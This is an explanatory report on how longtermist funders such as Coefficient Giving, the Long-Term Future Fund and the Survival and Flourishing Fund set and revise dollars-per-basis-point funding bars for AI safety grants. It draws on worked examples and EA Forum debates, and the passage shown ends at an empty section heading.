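# How longtermist funders set and revise the cost-effectiveness bar for AI safety grants

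## What a funding bar is and who sets one

A funding bar is the lowest impact per dollar at which a grantmaker will still make a grant. Any foundation with more good requests than money has one, even if nobody there has written it down. The foundation turns down projects below the bar, including some that it believes would do good.

This report covers the bars set by funders who support AI safety largely for longtermist reasons. AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future, thousands or even millions of years from now, matter so much that improving them should be among our main moral priorities. If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have probably not been born yet, so longtermists worry most about events that would cut that future short.

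Such an event is an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, for instance a collapse of civilization with no recovery. The examples in EA Forum's *Existential risk* include asteroids and supervolcanoes on the natural side, and accidents with synthetic biology and unaligned AI on the human side. (The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or time. Most of the funders below have ties to it.)

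No single grant changes the probability of extinction by much, so people who compare grants measure the change in basis points. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points. If the chance of existential catastrophe is 10% and a project brings it down to 9.99%, the project has averted one basis point. The EA Forum essay *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* specifies that the reduction is absolute, so cutting a 10% risk by one ten-thousandth of itself would avert only a tenth of a basis point.

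### The funders

Most of the money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and rely on a separate organization, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025), to find and assess the grants. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By November 2025 it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, for causes from malaria vaccines to the welfare of farm animals, as Coefficient Giving (2025) reported. It has funded AI safety work since 2015. Of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, over $200 million came from other donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

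Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety grants at about $400 million, roughly 70% of all the funding in its table. The bulletin warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that it may count some money twice.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked on a far smaller scale. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and gave modest sums to individuals and new projects. Its managers mostly did other work in the field and made grants on the side. Between March 2022 and March 2023 they received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, at an average of $34,600, according to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, August 2023). The LTFF gave just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds,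 the Centre's grantmaking arm. The managers closed it in 2026 because many other grantmakers had entered the field and the managers thought their other work would achieve more, as they explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. EA Funds has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund run by a new team.

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than a year. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supplied most of the money. At the launch in February 2022, the team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could deploy up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, *Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). Even the lower figure is nearly three times what the LTFF gave in nine years. When FTX collapsed, the staff resigned on 10 November 2022 and wrote in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had already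 committed to (Reynolds, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022).

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, provides the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which dates from 2019. SFF organizes rounds in which a panel of evaluators recommends grants to him. The 2025 round produced $34.33 million in recommended grants, against an advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. For 2026, SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million.

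Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, is mainly an adviser. Its staff investigate grants in AI and nuclear weapons policy and use its bar to decide which to recommend to wealthy donors, who make the final decision. It also has some money to spend at its own discretion. Its private fund, described in *Frontier AI Fund*, raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organizations. Longview takes no donations from frontier AI companies or their founders.

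The main events, in order:

- 2021: Writers on the EA Forum debate how many dollars a one-basis-point cut in existential risk is worth.
- 2022: The FTX Future Fund opens and collapses, and Open Philanthropy pauses most new longtermist commitments.
- 2023: Open Philanthropy resumes with a higher bar, and the LTFF publishes the threshold it applies to applications.
- 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving and directs more money than in any earlier year.
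- 2026: The LTFF closes, while larger funders plan for a wave of gifts from new AI fortunes.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder has five applications, each for $10 million, and knows how much existential risk each project would avert. The table lists them from best to worst. The last column gives the average cost if the funder funds that grant and every one above it.

| Grant | Basis points averted | Cost per basis point | Total spent so far | Average cost per basis point so far |
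|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $10M | $10M | $10M |
| B | 0.5 | $20M | $20M | $13M |
| C | 0.2 | $50M | $30M | $18M |
| D | 0.1 | $100M | $40M | $22M |
| E | 0.05 | $200M | $50M | $27M |

With $30 million to spend, the funder pays for A, B and C. Grant C is the marginal grant, meaning the last one the budget covers. The term can also mean the grant that would be funded next if the budget grew, which here is D. C costs $50 million per basis point, and that is the funder's bar, although any cut-off from $50 million up to just under $100 million would select the same grants because no application falls in between. The three grants together avert 1.7 basis points for $30 million, so the average cost is about $18 million per basis point.

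If this funder received another $10 million, the money would go to D and avert a tenth of a basis point. A donor who hears that the funder averts a basis point for every $18 million could easily mistake that average for the bar, and might expect the extra money to avert more than half a basis point. Zhang and Parikh wrote the Long-Term Future Fund post with this mistake in mind. They observed that people who give to a charity may assume they are paying for its average work, or even its best work, when what matters is the work that would not have happened without the extra money.

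If the budget grows to $40 million, the funder can also afford D, and the bar falls to $100 million per basis point. At $50 million it can afford E as well, and the bar falls to $200 million per basis point. The bar falls because the funder is reaching further down the list, but the total risk averted still rises, from 1.7 to 1.8 and then to 1.85 basis points. The LTFF's managers told donors to expect the same pattern from them, with a lower threshold the more money they raised, though they would still refuse any project they expected to do net harm.

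A deadline can lower a funder's bar, as a bigger budget can, because the funder has to spend its money on whatever applications have come in by then. When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed, it had roughly $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to give a quarter of that to the successor fund and to send much of the rest through a new joint funding round with other donors. They wrote in the LTFF announcement that one advantage of this plan was that they would not need to lower their bar significantly to finish spending the money.

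Additional good applicants make the bar stricter. If the budget is $30 million again and a sixth application, F, would avert 0.4 basis points for $10 million, F costs $25 million per basis point. The funder now pays for A, B and F and refuses C, although project C hasn't changed. The bar has moved from $50 million per basis point to $25 million. F could be a new idea or an old project whose previous backer has gone bankrupt.

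Something like this happened after FTX failed. In early 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking, announced the end of its funding pause in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. He attributed the much higher bar to the decline in other available funding and the growth of the community applying for it. The decline in funding brings in orphaned projects like F, and the community's growth brings in new ones. A fall in Meta's share price had also put pressure on Open Philanthropy's budget.

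A higher bar means a lower dollar figure, because the figure is the most a funder will pay per basis point. A funder who "raises the bar" from $50 million to $25 million per basis point now requires each dollar to achieve twice as much.

Inferring the bar from total spending is also risky. If the funder receives another $40 million and application F at the same time, it pays for A, B, F and C. Spending has risen by a third, but the marginal grant is C again, at the original $50 million per basis point. Spending can even rise along with the bar if good applications increase faster than the available money. Karnofsky expected roughly this at Open Philanthropy. He wrote that its longtermist funding would be flat or up in the coming years despite the higher bar, because so many good projects now had no other backer.

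The same logic applies between programs. Suppose a foundation's AI team turns down a $10 million grant at $50 million per basis point while its biosecurity team makes one at $100 million. Moving the $10 million from the biosecurity team to the AI team would avert an extra tenth of a basis point without increasing total spending. The foundation should keep moving money until each team's last grant is about equally cost-effective, at which point both teams have the same bar. Coefficient Giving describes its historical approach as "marginalist" in this sense, within causes and sometimes across them.

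Unlike the five applications in the table, most real projects can use more money or less. Each further dollar usually achieves a little less than the one before, so a funder may pay for the first half of a request and decline the second. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) accounts for this in its S-Process. For every applicant, each evaluator supplies a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much the next dollar would be worth at each level of funding. Tallinn supplies similar curves for how far he wants to defer to each evaluator, and software combines the two sets into proposed grants. According to SFF, he could then adjust the amounts himself in the 2025 round.

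### Three ways to express a bar

Unlike the funder in the example, no real funder knows what every grant will achieve. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a July 2026 review on the EA Forum, lists randomized trials as its first method and marks them "Impossible". Some other causes have outcomes that can be measured. For example, Coefficient Giving can judge its work on lead poisoning by the lead levels in a population. It has no such measure for the chance of a catastrophe from bioterrorism, and in such cases it relies more on qualitative comparison and on "stack ranking", which means ordering grants from best to worst.

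A funder can express its bar as a rank among past grants. Open Philanthropy did this in the winter of 2022–23, when it sorted its recent longtermist grants into tiers and told staff which tiers it would still fund. A funder can also use a score, as the LTFF did when its managers rated each application from −5 to +5 and approved it if the average exceeded a threshold. Both methods let grantmakers decide without estimating the probability of extinction. But a rank can show that grant A is better than grant B without showing that A is five times as valuable. Tiers and scores also mean little outside the organization that uses them, because nobody has a way to convert one funder's tiers into another's points.

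A price per unit of risk, such as dollars per basis point, is the form of bar that can, at least in principle, be compared across funders. The 2021 debate, titled *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* against a 0.01% reduction in existential risk, was about this price. The difficulty is estimating the basis points. One participant asked how others had arrived at their figures, and was by then more interested in the methods than in the estimates.

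## What a dollars-per-basis-point figure measures

Two people can name prices for a basis point that differ a thousandfold and still agree on every fact, because they may be answering different questions. Nuño Sempere, who writes about how to estimate the value of projects, separates three of them in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*:

- What is it worth to avert a basis point? To answer, multiply the years of life saved by what a year is worth to us. Sempere suggests $50,000 to $100,000 a year, or even more. Call the answer the value.
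- At what price would averting a basis point be as good a use of money as the best global health charities? The lives are the same, but each counts for only about $5,000, roughly the least it costs to save a life today. Call this the break-even price.
- What does a basis point cost at the best opportunity the funder can still find? Call this the cost.

Sempere compares this to buying headphones. He once estimated that good headphones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health, and he would probably pay $6,000 if he had no other choice. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so he doesn't need to. He suspects that many people have mixed up these questions when thinking about existential risk, and that they overvalue longtermist projects as a result.

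### The value

US agencies value a life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies that figure to AI. An American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, so one basis point (0.01%) is worth $1,000 per person. For 330 million Americans, the total is $330 billion, not counting people in other countries or future generations.

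Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the same method with deliberately cautious inputs. They consider a ten-basis-point cut in the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9, so the cut saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this sum at 7% a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, and get $646 billion, or about $65 billion per basis point. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the result is about $161 billion per basis point.

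How much a government should spend depends on how much risk each dollar removes, as well as on the value of removing it. Jones's baseline guess is that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the risk that money can eliminate, and he also tries shares from zero to 99%. When he ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of cases (Gilson 2026). In those cases, the risk was negligible or spending reduced it too little. Averting a basis point would still have been worth hundreds of dollars to each American, but it would have cost more than that.

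### The break-even price for people alive today

In the 2021 debate, a forum user called Khorton worked out the break-even price for someone who cares only about people already alive. A basis point of extinction risk, spread over 7 billion people, is 700,000 deaths in expectation:

7 billion × 0.0001 × $5,000 = $3.5 billion

The inputs have changed little since. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists four programs that save a life for $3,500 to $5,500 on average. With a world population of 8 billion, the break-even price is now $2.8 billion to $4.4 billion per basis point.

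If each of the same 700,000 lives counted for $10 million, the basis point would be worth $7 trillion. Another commenter on Jones's paper said that GiveWell's charities save a life for about 1/2,000 of the US government's figure. The two prices are compatible because people in rich countries will pay millions to protect a life, while a donor can still save some children's lives for a few thousand dollars each.

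The $3.5 billion could be too high or too low. It may be too high because GiveWell's charities mostly save children under five, while extinction would kill people of all ages, who on average have fewer years left to lose. Some projects would also reduce the risk only after decades, when many of the people now alive will have died anyway. It may be too low because most longtermists think extinction is far worse than the sum of the individual deaths. But some people hold that creating new happy people has little or no value. For them, as *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* explains, the deaths of people now alive account for most of the harm of extinction, so a figure like Khorton's captures most of the value of preventing it.

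The break-even price matters to a donor who is choosing between causes. A donor who could fund either malaria nets or AI safety research should prefer the research only if it averts a basis point for less than the break-even price. Coefficient Giving faces this choice because it funds both. Sempere notes that its old estimate of $200 trillion per world saved is also a break-even figure, because Coefficient Giving was looking for a level at which longtermist spending would beat global health.

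Advocates can go wrong by counting the enormous number of possible future people as beneficiaries and then applying the government's usual price per life. Shulman and Thornley object to this combination. They argue that if governments funded everything that passed this test, most citizens would find the spending unacceptable.

### Adding future people

Sempere extended Khorton's calculation to later generations. Suppose that the population stays at N forever, that a year of life is worth $X, and that each year counts for a fraction d less than the year before. The whole future is then worth N × X × (1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + …), which adds up to N × X / d. One basis point of that is

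0.0001 × N × X / d

The discount rate d can mean that the donor cares less about later people, or that there is a yearly chance of extinction that nobody can prevent. Either way, 1/d is the number of years the future effectively lasts. The first three columns below are Sempere's inputs.

| N | X | d | Effective years (1/d) | Price per basis point | Same, with X = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $5,000 | 5% | 20 | $70 billion | $1.4 billion |
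| 10 billion | $10,000 | 3% | 33 | $333 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | $100 trillion | $1 trillion |

The price rises about 1,400-fold from the first row to the last, and the discount rate accounts for a factor of 500. Sempere hardly discounts future people, so he chose 0.01% as the rate he would use if he were planning for the whole world.

X should be the cost of a year of life, because the formula adds it once for every year, but $5,000 is the cost of saving a whole life. The last column instead uses $100, which Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, takes as the cost of a year of life through the best global health charities. The first row then falls to $1.4 billion, which is less than Khorton's figure even though it includes future people and his calculation did not. This is because, at 5% a year, the entire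 future counts for only 20 years, and most people now alive can expect to live longer than that.

Thorstad's own concern is the risk of extinction from other causes, which he calls background risk. Averting one danger gains little if another kills humanity soon afterwards. He shows that cutting this century's risk by an amount f is worth f × v / r, where v is the value of one century of human life and r is the total risk per century. This is Sempere's formula with centuries in place of years. For ten billion people and $100 per year of life, a basis point is worth $1 trillion if r is 1%, but only $50 billion if r is 20%. So the more risk someone expects in future centuries, the less they should pay to reduce the risk in this one. Longtermists can avoid this conclusion if they expect the risk to drop soon to a permanently low level, because r would then be high only for a short time.

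The correction can reverse a choice between causes. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that a $250 billion biosecurity program would buy a year of life for $18 to $50 in one of their models, which is less than $100. Thorstad added a background risk of 20% per century and assumed that the program would reduce biological risk only in the present century. These changes raised the cost per year of life to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a background risk of 1%, it was still $1,800 to $5,000.

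Both formulas also assume a steady population, and a participant in the 2021 debate thought the assumption so unrealistic that the results were of little help. Sempere answered that a steady population gives a lower bound, since humanity might grow. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whose figures Thorstad reproduces, estimate 10^14 future lives if ten billion people per century live on Earth for a million years, and 10^36 if humanity settles the Milky Way.

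But the population might shrink. *Depopulation and longtermism* outlines a chapter by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who calculate that if the whole world reached and kept the current US fertility rate, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350. At $5,000 a life, with no discounting, a basis point of that future is worth at most $15 billion.

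*How do longtermists respond to with a whimper depopulation* argues in reply that low fertility is very recent, and that the projection assumes it will last many times longer than it has so far. Housing and land, which now limit family size, would also become much cheaper as the population fell. Thorstad doubts that high-fertility groups will reverse the decline, because their fertility is falling quickly too and children don't reliably inherit their parents' norms about family size. He also points out that the largest population estimates describe how many people the galaxy could hold, not how many will live there. Extrapolating a few decades of birth rates over centuries can't settle this, so a break-even price that includes future people is uncertain by at least several orders of magnitude.

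### Why only the cost can serve as a bar

A funder choosing between AI safety grants doesn't need to know how many people will ever live. In 2021, participants put the money available to effective altruism at about $50 billion. Spending all of it would avert about 14 basis points at $3.5 billion per basis point, and less than one at $70 billion per basis point.

A bar that high also wouldn't help a funder choose between applications. All five grants in the earlier example would clear a bar of $3.5 billion, but the funder's $30 million would cover only three.

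One participant recognized this as a standard problem in microeconomics, that of getting the most out of a fixed budget. Let b₁(x₁) be the number of basis points that project 1 averts with x₁ dollars, and so on for the other projects. Let V be the value of a basis point and B the budget. The funder wants to maximize

V × (b₁(x₁) + b₂(x₂) + …), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … = B

V multiplies the results of every project equally, so the best way to divide the budget is the same whether V is $3.5 billion or $100 trillion. With that division, the next dollar averts the same small amount of risk in every funded project, as with the AI and biosecurity teams earlier. If that amount is λ basis points, the bar is 1/λ dollars per basis point. The bar therefore depends on the budget and the available projects, but not on V.

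Linch Zhang, who had started the debate, objected that people normally keep buying a good until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to them, so a funder who valued the world at $200 trillion should keep buying basis points until they cost $20 billion each. That is right if the funder has enough money to reach that price, but one with a limited budget runs out long before, and whatever it overpays for one basis point it can't spend on a cheaper one. Another participant observed that the best rate of spending from a fixed endowment wouldn't change if the whole galaxy were at stake as well as the Earth.

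V matters again for a funder with enough money to exhaust the cheap opportunities. If the next basis point would cost more than the break-even price, the money would do more good in global health. The break-even price is therefore the highest bar, in dollars per basis point, that a funder willing to support both causes should set. The bar should be lower, possibly far lower, as long as cheaper basis points are available.

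### Which catastrophe, and by when

The cost of a basis point also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Zhang defined existential risk in the debate as the risk of an outcome that would permanently reduce the value of Earth-originating intelligent life to less than 50% of what it could otherwise be. (He had first suggested 90% of an optimal future.) One critic thought the future might well be worth less than half its potential even without a catastrophe, which makes it unclear what the 50% measures. The definition also includes some outcomes that are much worse than others, so there is no single price for avoiding them. The critic preferred to ask about extinction alone, using the example of how much you would pay to deflect an asteroid that has a 0.01% chance of killing everyone and that nobody else will notice.

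Under a broader definition of catastrophe, the same grant averts more basis points of risk, but each basis point represents less harm on average. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 0.1%, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. Shulman and Thornley assume that such a war would kill at least 5 billion people. A $50 million project that reduced each probability by one hundredth of its value would avert 0.1 basis points of existential risk, at $500 million per basis point, and 5 basis points of global catastrophe risk, at $10 million per basis point.

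Shulman and Thornley use Ord's 10% estimate for both existential and global catastrophe from AI. If a funder switched from measuring existential risk to measuring global catastrophic risk, the cost per basis point would therefore fall by a factor of 50 for nuclear projects but stay the same for AI safety.

The time horizon has a similar effect. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures for AI, pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% risk over the next century, which is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. A project that permanently removes 1% of this risk averts 17 basis points over the century, but fewer than two over the next decade. If nearly all of a project's effect comes in the next few years, the choice of horizon makes little difference. When someone asked Zhang which period he had in mind, he chose 100 years, to match Ord's book.

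Reducing extinction risk by one basis point is much harder over much longer periods. If the risk is r per century, humanity survives n centuries with probability (1 − r)^n. To have even a one-in-10,000 chance of lasting a million years, it would need to keep r below about 0.09%. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. If every century were that risky, cutting the million-year risk by one basis point would mean making each century more than 150 times safer. Thorstad objects to discussing risk over such long periods because people today can do something about the danger in this century but probably very little about the danger a thousand centuries from now.

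Separate dangers also overlap. Removing a 0.01% risk lowers total risk by a full basis point only if the other risks are small. If something else has a 50% chance of destroying humanity in the same period, removing the first risk lowers total risk by half a basis point.

### Buying a basis point or giving one up

One participant in the debate first said they would feel comfortable claiming that $50 million could buy a basis point. They then asked themselves whether they would take that much away from longtermist work in exchange for one basis point, decided they wouldn't, and lowered the figure to $25 million. They suspected that other people's answers were also too high, because anyone who wants to be confident that the money is enough will name a generous sum.

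Even a funder with perfect knowledge can get two prices. The funder with $30 million in the earlier example would pay $100 million per basis point for its next grant, D. If it lost $10 million, it would have to drop grant C, which averts risk at $50 million per basis point. It would use the first price to decide whether to raise more money and the second to decide whether to cut its budget. The two would be nearly equal for very small changes in funding, but $10 million is a third of this funder's budget.

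## Published figures, from $5 million to $20 billion per basis point

Published prices for a basis point range from about $5 million to $20 billion. The $20 billion figure was never a price for AI safety grants, though it is easy to mistake for the largest funder's own bar because it came from inside Open Philanthropy.

### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained the reasoning in January 2021 in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. (80,000 Hours gives career advice, and Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.)

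Cotra had been trying to work out what Open Philanthropy's last dollar would buy. Tuna and Moskovitz want to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes, and if returns diminish, the last dollar they give will be the least valuable. Each dollar spent now leaves one less to give at the end, so in theory Open Philanthropy should fund everything it finds each year that beats the last dollar, and keep the rest of the money.

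Suppose a funder's last dollar will avert risk at $100 million per basis point. A grant at $80 million per basis point is then worth making today, even if much better ones will turn up next year, because it would displace the least cost-effective grants, not those better ones. A grant at $120 million per basis point isn't worth making, even if the money would otherwise go unspent for decades.

A funder who follows this rule also wants to know how quickly it will spend its money. For global health, one of Cotra's colleagues was building a model in which the endowment grows by a fixed percentage each year, while the opportunities get worse by another fixed percentage as other donors take them or diseases become rarer. The best policy in such a model is to give away a constant share of the endowment each year. That share could be zero if investments grow fast enough, or very large if the opportunities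 are disappearing.

Cotra didn't expect a constant share to suit AI risk. She thought the most good opportunities would come roughly five or ten years before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. Before then, few people would be working on the problem and nobody would know what form it would take. Later, so much other money might have arrived that Open Philanthropy's would matter less. She therefore focused on how much good the last dollar would do on the longtermist side.

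### Pathogen research as a stand-in

In global health, the value of the last dollar has an obvious lower limit because that dollar could always go to GiveDirectly. The charity gives cash to extremely poor people and could absorb all of Open Philanthropy's money without running short of recipients. Those recipients are about 100 times poorer than the average American, so Cotra put the return at about 100 to one.

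Cotra wanted a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", one large program that could take billions of dollars with roughly constant returns. AI safety didn't suit this in 2021 because the field was tiny and much of the work was thinking, which is cheap. Open Philanthropy had already judged climate change substantially worse by longtermist standards than AI or biosecurity. Biology, unlike AI safety, is expensive and has a large workforce that a funder could pay to work on the right problems.

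She settled on research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Developing a vaccine or antiviral and starting to distribute it took several months to a year, and she thought heavy spending could cut that to a month or a few weeks. The money would go to vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, stockpiles, equipment for sequencing a virus where it first appears, and better ways of predicting which molecules will bind to it.

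Cotra assumed that civilization would eventually develop this ability anyway. The program would only bring it forward by several months or a year, so its benefit is a portion of the existential risk from pandemics during that time. For example, if pandemics carried two basis points of existential risk a year and the technology would halve that risk, having it in 2040 instead of 2041 would avert one basis point.

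Using her own inputs, Cotra estimated a cost of roughly $200 trillion per world saved. She scaled this up from a program that would cost billions of dollars and save a small fraction of a world. One world is 10,000 basis points, so her estimate works out to about $20 billion per basis point.

She meant this to be conservative. Open Philanthropy would probably spread its money over several areas instead of putting it all into one, and she thought AI work was more cost-effective at the time, though she didn't say by how much. She wanted to know whether longtermists could spend the whole fortune reasonably well if they had to, and she thought they could. Two hundred trillion dollars was less than two years of the world's output, and saving the world might be worth decades of that output.

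The result had little effect on what Open Philanthropy did next. Its longtermist staff were short of good grants rather than money, and wanted to fund essentially every grant that was more cost-effective than their last dollar of spending.

A lower bound on impact per dollar implies an upper bound on the price of a basis point. If the least cost-effective thing a funder might ever buy costs $20 billion per basis point, everything else it buys will be cheaper, possibly by a factor of hundreds. In the 2021 debate, Linch Zhang at first read the $20 billion as a funding bar and couldn't reconcile it with his own estimates or with the grants Open Philanthropy was making. Another participant pointed him to the words "conservative" and "lower bound" in the interview.

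Open Philanthropy used the figure as a break-even price, but Cotra derived it as a cost, by estimating what a pathogen program would achieve. That cost is several times the break-even price when only people alive today count, so by that measure the program is less cost-effective than global health spending.

It wins on most of the longtermist valuations given earlier, including Thorstad's $50 billion for a future with a 20% risk of extinction every century. But it would narrowly lose if the world's population shrank as Geruso and Spears calculate, because that would cap the price at $15 billion.

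Cotra had already started on a successor estimate more directly about AI. She planned to look for about ten AI-related projects that could each use a tenth of the money, and to make a best guess instead of a cautious one. Nine days after the interview, in a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum (*AMA*, Cotra 2021), she wrote that she was thinking about how AI might cause a catastrophe and how much risk the last longtermist dollar could remove.

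### Zhang's scale

Zhang wanted a price that research groups could use to choose what to study. He gave two examples based on Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk this century. Ord puts the risk from asteroids at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. If funders value a basis point at $100 million, eliminating that risk is worth $1 million, and researchers shouldn't spend long on asteroid projects that cost much more. Ord puts the risk from climate change at one in a thousand, or ten basis points, so the same price would justify spending up to $1 billion to eliminate it.

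In November 2021, Zhang gave his own answer as a scale, assuming the money would come from a funder with plenty of cash, such as Open Philanthropy.

| Cost per basis point | Zhang's position |
|---|---|
| $100M | Fund it, if the estimate is resilient |
| $300M | Lean towards funding it if it can't wait; otherwise do more research first |
| $1B | Lean weakly against funding it for now, but pay for research and early work |
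| Far above $10B | Don't fund it, and lean weakly against studying it in depth |

A resilient estimate is one that further investigation is unlikely to change much. Requiring one excludes many projects. Someone asked Zhang whether he would also pay $100,000 for a thousandth of a basis point, which is the same rate. He said yes, but he didn't know how anyone could robustly estimate an effect that small, and the staff time to find and assess such a project would cost a good part of the $100,000. The best candidate he could think of was a cheap way to remove a tenth of the asteroid risk.

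He had two reasons to keep studying projects at $1 billion per basis point. The movement might receive more money and be able to afford them later. Governments or other billionaires might also pay for a project if the case for it was simple enough and somebody had already done the groundwork. He made an exception for very large, clear-cut plans even above $10 billion. If someone had a guaranteed $100 trillion solution to AI risk, he would want people to research it, although no philanthropist could afford it. With AI risk at 10%, that plan would cost $100 billion per basis point.

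When another participant asked where the numbers came from, Zhang said he had worked backwards from a single project. People had thought it not worth funding a few years earlier and now thought it was, though they had learned nothing important about it in between. He inferred that the bar had moved past the project, so the project's cost per basis point showed roughly where the bar was.

He then raised the figure for two reasons. First, he suspected that he was biased in favor of the project and that grantmakers thought it averted less risk than he estimated. If they thought it averted half as much, they were accepting twice the price per basis point. Second, he expected more money to arrive than the decision to fund this project implied.

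The method is sensible, since it starts from an actual funding decision. But Zhang declined to name the project, so nobody could check his estimate of its effect, and the scale depends on that estimate. He had some support from a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, who informally gave him similar numbers. A friend also got a slightly lower figure by dividing all the money available to effective altruism by all the remaining existential risk, then adjusting for the marginal dollar being worth less than the average one. With $50 billion and Ord's overall risk of one in six, that division gives $30 million per basis point before the adjustment. To reach $100 million, the marginal basis point would have to cost a little over three times the average.

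In September 2022, Zhang added a warning that his figures were off-the-cuff and not at all robust. He didn't think it was crazy to rely on them roughly when time was short, but he worried that others would base large decisions on them and then cite one another. This had already started to happen. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* mentions an unpublished document in which Thomas Kwa used Zhang's estimate to derive prices for many activities in effective altruism. SoGive, a charity evaluator, also tentatively suggested using the median of the answers in the debate as a threshold.

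By then Zhang thought averting a basis point probably cost more than he had said. But he also thought overspending on marginal projects did more damage than underspending, which was a reason to keep the price down. FTX collapsed less than two months later, and much of the new money he had allowed for never came.

Zhang was speaking for himself. He later co-wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's account of its marginal grants, but the fund expressed its bar as a score rather than a price per basis point.

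### A billion dollars from gut feeling

Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, made a very rough gut estimate of $1 billion per basis point, and probably more at the margin. (He was not the grantmaker Zhang had consulted.) He was sure that the projects then being funded were more cost-effective than that. But he saw little hope of expanding them drastically without losing most of what made them good, and the movement had plenty of money and was shorter on other resources.

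Habryka's figure and Zhang's $100 million may be compatible, because Habryka was thinking about what large additional sums could buy. At $1 billion per basis point, the $50 billion then available would avert half a percentage point of risk. A funder who expects existing projects to stop growing might well accept that price, but one who thinks a few more good organizations could each absorb tens of millions of dollars should hold out for a lower one.

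### Imagining the money gone

Another participant assumed that effective altruism had $50 billion, imagined losing various amounts of it, and estimated how likely an existential catastrophe would then be in the next 100 years. The last column below shows each further loss divided by the risk it adds.

| Money lost | Risk | Cost per basis point of the latest loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | – |
| $2B | 10.13% | $154M |
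| $5B | 10.35% | $136M |
| $10B | 10.8% | $111M |
| $20B | 12% | $83M |
| $50B | 17% | $60M |

The participant estimated $154 million per basis point, based on the loss of the first $2 billion. A community that loses $2 billion will drop its least valuable projects, so this is effectively a last-dollar estimate for the whole movement. The participant suspected that most existing grants did better. The full $50 billion averts seven percentage points of risk at an average of $71 million per basis point, about half the marginal price.

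These estimates are guesses stated to a hundredth of a percentage point, and small changes in them greatly change the price per basis point. If the participant had written 10.1% instead of 10.13%, the price would have been $200 million, and at 10.2% it would have been $100 million. Still, the exercise forces people to be consistent. Anyone who says that the movement's money removes several percentage points of risk, and also that a marginal basis point costs $10 billion, has to explain why early spending reduces so much more risk per dollar than later spending.

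The participant who lowered their price from $50 million to $25 million, after asking whether they would give up the money as readily as spend it, meant well-directed funding. For actual longtermist funding, some of it poorly directed, their figures were twice as high, falling from $100 million to $50 million. They noted that the Long-Term Future Fund had spent less than $6 million in its history to that point. It seemed wrong to them that $100 million, more than 16 times that amount, should be worth a single basis point.

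Zhang agreed that he would much rather take money from Open Philanthropy's reserves than from existing organizations. One would expect this if Open Philanthropy had more money than it could find grants for, since its reserves would go to marginal projects while existing organizations were already spending their money on better ones. The higher price therefore applies to reserves and the lower one to money already in use, so a funder with a large endowment should use the higher one.

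### Working backwards from a comparison of funds

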